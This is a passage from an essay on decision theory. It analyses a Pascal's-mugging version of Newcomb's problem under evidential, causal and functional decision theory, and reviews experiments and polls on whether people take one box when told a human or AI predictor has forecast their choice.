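*h* × (2*R* − 1) > *K*/*M*

If you are certain that she is honest, *h* is 1 and the inequality becomes the usual accuracy threshold. If you doubt her honesty, even a perfect predictor may not be enough to justify one-boxing. Suppose *h* is 0.001 and *R* is 0.99, so the left side is 0.00098. With $1,000 in the transparent box and a $1 million prize, the right side is 0.001, so you should take both boxes. Two-boxing is worth $1,010 on average and one-boxing $990.

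If she says the prize is $10 million and you don't change *h*, the right side falls to 0.0001. One-boxing is now worth $9,900 and two-boxing $1,100, so you should take one box. She has only named a larger sum, and you have no new evidence that she can predict anything or has any money.

The table shows how large the prize has to be at 99% accuracy, with $1,000 in the transparent box.

| Probability that she is honest | Prize above which EDT recommends one box |
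|---|---|
| 1 | $1,020 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.02 million |
| 1 in a million | $1.02 billion |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | $10.2 quintillion |

For any fixed *h* above zero, a large enough prize makes EDT recommend taking only the opaque box. The stranger can turn this into a mugging just by asking you to put your own $1,000 in the transparent box. If you follow EDT and she promises enough, you will leave your money behind and take only an opaque box that is almost certainly empty.

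If you're certain that your choice can't influence what's in the boxes, CDT tells you to take both and keep your $1,000, whatever *h*, *R* and *M* are. Even a causal decision theorist who would give Pascal's mugger the wallet would take both boxes here, because leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't cause anyone to pay them. But if you think your choice might influence the contents, a larger prize lowers the probability of influence at which CDT favors one-boxing. For a prize of $10 million, that threshold is only 1 in 10,000.

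FDT offers less protection. You multiply the left side of the inequality by the probability that an honest stranger would be modelling how you reason, but a large enough prize can still make one-boxing the better choice.

An evidential decision theorist can use the same replies as Pascal. The most natural is that *h* should fall as the prize grows, since fewer strangers have $10 million to give away than $1 million. If *h* fell from 1 in 1,000 to less than 1 in 9,800, EDT would still recommend both boxes. They could also consider the probability *g* that she does the opposite of what she says, and fills the box for people she expects to take both. The condition for one-boxing then becomes

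(*h* − *g*) × (2*R* − 1) > *K*/*M*

If *g* equals *h*, no prize is large enough. But as in the alley, someone who has told you one rule is presumably a little more likely to follow it than the opposite rule, and a large enough prize could make that small difference decisive.

Even so, taking one box for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 million needn't be foolish. Yudkowsky complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any high-stakes decision, even when the probability isn't especially low. If you had good reason to think that one in 1,000 such strangers was honest about prizes of $10 million, one-boxing would be an ordinary long shot for an evidential decision theorist. It becomes a mugging when *h* is little more than a guess and only the size of the prize makes one-boxing look worthwhile.

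The stranger could replace some of that guesswork with evidence by playing 100 games for $100 prizes while you watched. If her forecasts were nearly always right for both one-boxers and two-boxers, you would have good evidence of her accuracy, although people might choose differently when more money was at stake. You would also know that she pays $100 prizes, but you would still have to guess whether she had put $10 million in a closed box.

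## What people do when told that their choice has been predicted

Psychologists have offered people games much like the stranger's, usually with a predictor that couldn't predict anything and sometimes with a made-up track record. The results show how people respond when told that their choice has been predicted. Which response is rational is a separate question, and under each theory the answer doesn't depend on how many people one-box.

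### An invented record

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky studied 40 people who had just played several dozen rounds of games like the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. The experimenters then told them that a program from MIT had analysed their choices and predicted what each person would do in one last problem. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held 250 points or nothing. The experimenters claimed that 92% of the people who had so far taken only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both boxes.

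With this record, 65% of the participants took only Box B. On the stated figures, evidential decision theory gives one-boxing an expected value of 230 points and two-boxing 62.5, so it implies that the 35% who took both boxes chose badly. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, so by that standard the other 65% chose badly.

Shafir and Tversky thought the one-boxers hadn't worked through the possibilities. In the earlier games, some players competed when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Similarly, someone might take both boxes after seeing inside Box B, whatever was there, but take only Box B before looking. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, which means acting as if you could influence the outcome without believing you can. An evidentialist needn't accept this diagnosis, since evidential decision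 theory also recommends taking one box before you look and both afterwards.

Neal doubts that this experiment was a true Newcomb problem. He considers it a minor flaw that the stated accuracy was 92% for one-boxers but 83% for two-boxers. He is more concerned that only about a dollar was at stake, so the participants may not have cared mainly about the money. They had little reason to question the predictor's record or think for long, and the session took about 40 minutes. Neal also can't tell whether they had good grounds for applying the record to themselves, given what they knew about their own thinking.

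Ahmed suspects that the participants thought the program had detected their initial inclinations. They would have known those inclinations themselves, so under EDT they should have taken both boxes. Neal agrees that this would follow if the participants thought the program worked that way, but sees little reason to believe they did.

Because everyone heard the same track record for the predictor, the experiment also can't show how many of the 65%, if any, would have taken one box without hearing it.

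### The same record with opposite results

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two online experiments in which participants imagined a game show with a machine that had made 2 million predictions and never been wrong. They could take or refuse $1,000, and the machine had already sent $1 million to their bank account if it had predicted that they would refuse. Refusing the $1,000 is therefore equivalent to one-boxing.

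In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, or 85%. In the second, only 31 of 92 did, or 34%.

The second experiment differed from the first in three ways. The researchers added a sentence to the description saying that the machine had collected information about the players before the show. They also recruited people through a different website and checked that they understood all four possible outcomes, whereas the first experiment had asked only about the two in which the machine was right. The researchers think the extra questions probably mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had also described a program that relied on earlier information, and most of their participants still took one box.

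On this account, people who hear of a very strong correlation tacitly assume that one thing causes the other. Thinking about what would happen if the machine were wrong reminds them that whether the money is there is already settled. This fits Ninan's suggestion that one-boxers faintly suspect that their choice makes a difference. But because all three changes were made together, it is unclear which of them reversed the majority. Each experiment also excluded about 71% of its participants for failing checks on attention or understanding, so the results come from an unusually careful minority.

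The researchers also asked what people would prefer to learn if they woke the next morning unable to remember their choice. Joyce thinks a causal decision theorist can take the $1,000 and still prefer the news that they had refused it, because anyone who refused it is almost certainly a millionaire. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers instead preferred to learn that they had taken it. They may have wanted to hear that they had done what they thought was right, but they don't seem to have separated good news from good choices as causal decision theorists do.

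### A predictor with no stated record

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 people in total, who were told nothing about the predictor's accuracy. In the main game, Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing, and participants kept what they won.

In Study 1, 41 of 100 people took one box when they believed an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided what went in Box B. In Study 2, which had 601 participants, 45% took one box with an AI predictor and 15% did with a random generator. Another group first talked with a chatbot, which asked about things like their last expensive purchase and finished by telling them it knew what they would do next. In this group 42% took one box, so the conversation made no clear difference.

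Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That seems too high, because 15% to 26% of people left $1 behind even when a wheel determined what was in the box. Neither evidential nor causal decision theory gives a reason to do this, so perhaps they misunderstood the game or felt like gambling. The AI predictor raised one-boxing above that level by 15 percentage points in Study 1 and by 27 to 30 in Study 2, which is a better estimate of how many people it influenced.

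Predictions by human experts have this effect too. In Study 3, 303 people considered three imaginary situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, and makes offers only to candidates it expects not to interview elsewhere. You then decide whether to turn down an interview with another company. Across the three situations, 11% made the choice equivalent to one-boxing when there was no prediction, 27% when an AI had made one, and 37% when a human expert had. Some of the gap between AI and human experts may reflect dislike of AI. One participant wouldn't want to work for a company that used AI this way, which is a good reason to go to the other interview whatever the prediction was.

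Participants' beliefs about the predictor's accuracy explain surprisingly little about their choices. In Study 2, after choosing but before seeing the result, people estimated how often the predictor would match their choice if they played 100 times. The average estimate was 62% to 63% for the AI and about 50% for the random generator. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates for the AI.

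With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above 66.7%, a much higher threshold than in the standard problem. Someone with the average belief of 62% should have taken both boxes under either theory, since the expected winnings were $1.86 from one-boxing and $2.14 from two-boxing. Some individuals must have given higher estimates, but if EDT explained who took one box, the one-boxers should have been clearly more confident in the AI than the two-boxers.

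Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also expect their final choice to match the one they anticipate making, and so treat that choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. A model that mixes this kind of reasoning with causal reasoning fits the data much better than a purely causal model, but only slightly better than a purely evidential one. But each person chose only once, so the researchers couldn't measure this expectation for individuals. They estimated it for whole groups from the same choices it was supposed to explain.

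Some of the participants' written explanations suggest a simpler possibility, that they may have been trying to outwit the predictor. One participant who took only Box B wrote, "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict." But if the AI had expected this person to take both boxes, Box B was empty, and taking it alone paid nothing, the worst result in the game. Naito and Shirado print only a selection of replies, so it is unclear how many people made this mistake.

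Naito and Shirado also calculate that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%. Both figures represent the same loss of about 43 cents per person, as a share of either the $4 available if Box B was always full or the $1 available if it was always empty. The calculation works because the AI made no real predictions, so one-boxers were no more likely than two-boxers to find the $3 in Box B. With a predictor that was right 90% of the time, one-boxers would have averaged $2.70 and two-boxers $1.30. The losses therefore don't show that one-boxers reasoned badly, and the researchers don't claim that they did.

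### How fixed forecasts became more accurate

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the forecast and the result after each one. The AI forecast one-boxing for about half of them and two-boxing for the rest. It never changed anyone's forecast, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

The forecasts became more accurate because some players changed their choices. In the group forecast to take both boxes, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and could see that taking both would have paid $1. Some of these players switched to taking both, which made their forecasts correct. In the other group, Box B was always full. One-boxers got $3 and two-boxers got $4, and the proportion taking one box stayed about the same.

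Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a prediction brings about what it predicts. Ordinary learning could also explain it, since people would presumably learn to take the extra dollar if Box B were always empty for any other reason.

In the last round, 30.6% of the group forecast to take both boxes still took only one. Naito and Shirado take this as evidence that the AI influenced people even after its predictions had repeatedly failed, because only 15.3% took one box with the random generator in Study 2. But a forecast that someone will take both boxes fails only if they take one, so anyone who had taken both every time had seen only correct predictions. The people in Study 2 had also played only once, and might have chosen differently after four rounds of feedback.

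The published percentages imply roughly these numbers for the last round.

| | The AI always forecast one-boxing | The AI always forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 49 people, $3 each | 31 people, $0 each |
| Took both boxes | 51 people, $4 each | 70 people, $1 each |

The researchers had assigned the forecasts at random, but 61% of one-boxers found the $3, compared with 42% of two-boxers. The forecasts tended to match the choices because earlier results had influenced the players. Someone who saw only these percentages would see signs of modest skill in the AI, even after checking its accuracy separately for each choice, since it seems to have been right about 61% of one-boxers and 58% of two-boxers.

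That record would be no use to a new player, who hasn't yet seen any results, or to an experienced one, since someone who has found Box B empty four times in a row already has a good idea of what is in it. You could test whether a predictor has real skill by looking only at each player's first game. In Study 4, the AI was right in about half of those.

A predictor can also affect its own accuracy by announcing it. Neal considers a predictor that claims to be right 70% of the time, but is right only 65% of the time about people who believe the claim. If it then announces 65%, it might be right only 60% of the time, and so on down to 50%, the only claim that would come true. Neal thinks this is possible but unlikely, because people who trust a predictor less may take both boxes more often without becoming harder to predict.

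There is some evidence that real predictors could beat chance. Shafir and Tversky worked out afterwards that a simple rule based on people's earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal points out that this is probably an overestimate, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) report predicting 73% of choices from people's mouse movements before they decided. This figure combines one-boxers and two-boxers, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many people took one box. If 65% did, as in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, predicting one-boxing for everyone would be right 65% of the time.

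### What the polls add

Large polls of the public have favoured one box, though not always by much. In *Newcomb's Paradox*, Johnson (2025) quotes a 2016 *Guardian* poll in which 53.5% of 31,854 voters chose one box and 46.5% chose both. Yost and Mebius report in *the obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a video for the YouTube channel Veritasium, that two-thirds of the more than 24,000 viewers who responded chose one box. Participants in both polls were self-selected and had no money at stake.

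In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, philosophers leaned towards two boxes. 31% gave an answer other than one box or two, and another 714 respondents skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

The public's preference for one box is not good evidence for EDT. The public majority disappeared in the second game-show experiment, and many one-boxers may have assumed that their choice affected the money, in which case taking one box would be the right choice under CDT too. Decision theorists mostly favour two boxes and have at least considered the arguments, but people who find CDT convincing may be more likely to become decision theorists.

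### The missing comparison

The experiments don't show how much a better record would change people's choices.

| Experiment | Stated record | Sums offered | Took one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 92% of one-boxers and 17% of two-boxers found the prize | 20 and 250 points | 65% |
| Game show, first experiment | 2 million predictions, no errors | $1,000 and $1 million, imaginary | 85% |
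| Game show, second experiment | 2 million predictions, no errors | $1,000 and $1 million, imaginary | 34% |
| Naito and Shirado, Study 1 | None | $1 and $3 | 41% |
| Naito and Shirado, Study 2 | None | $1 and $3 | 42% to 45% |

People who were told nothing about the predictor's record took one box more often than people in the second game-show experiment, who were told the record was perfect. The perfect record may not be the reason, because the sums of money, the instructions and the participants also differed.

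The evidence doesn't include an experiment that varies only the stated accuracy. Researchers could offer everyone the same $1 and $3, and tell some people that the predictor was right 55% of the time, others 75% and others 95%. If people followed EDT and believed the figures, they would take both boxes at 55% and one box at 75% and 95%. If they followed CDT and were sure that they couldn't affect the contents, they would take both boxes at every level. A gradual rise in one-boxing would be harder to interpret, because a better record might also make people suspect that their choice affects what is in the box, so the researchers would need to ask about that too.
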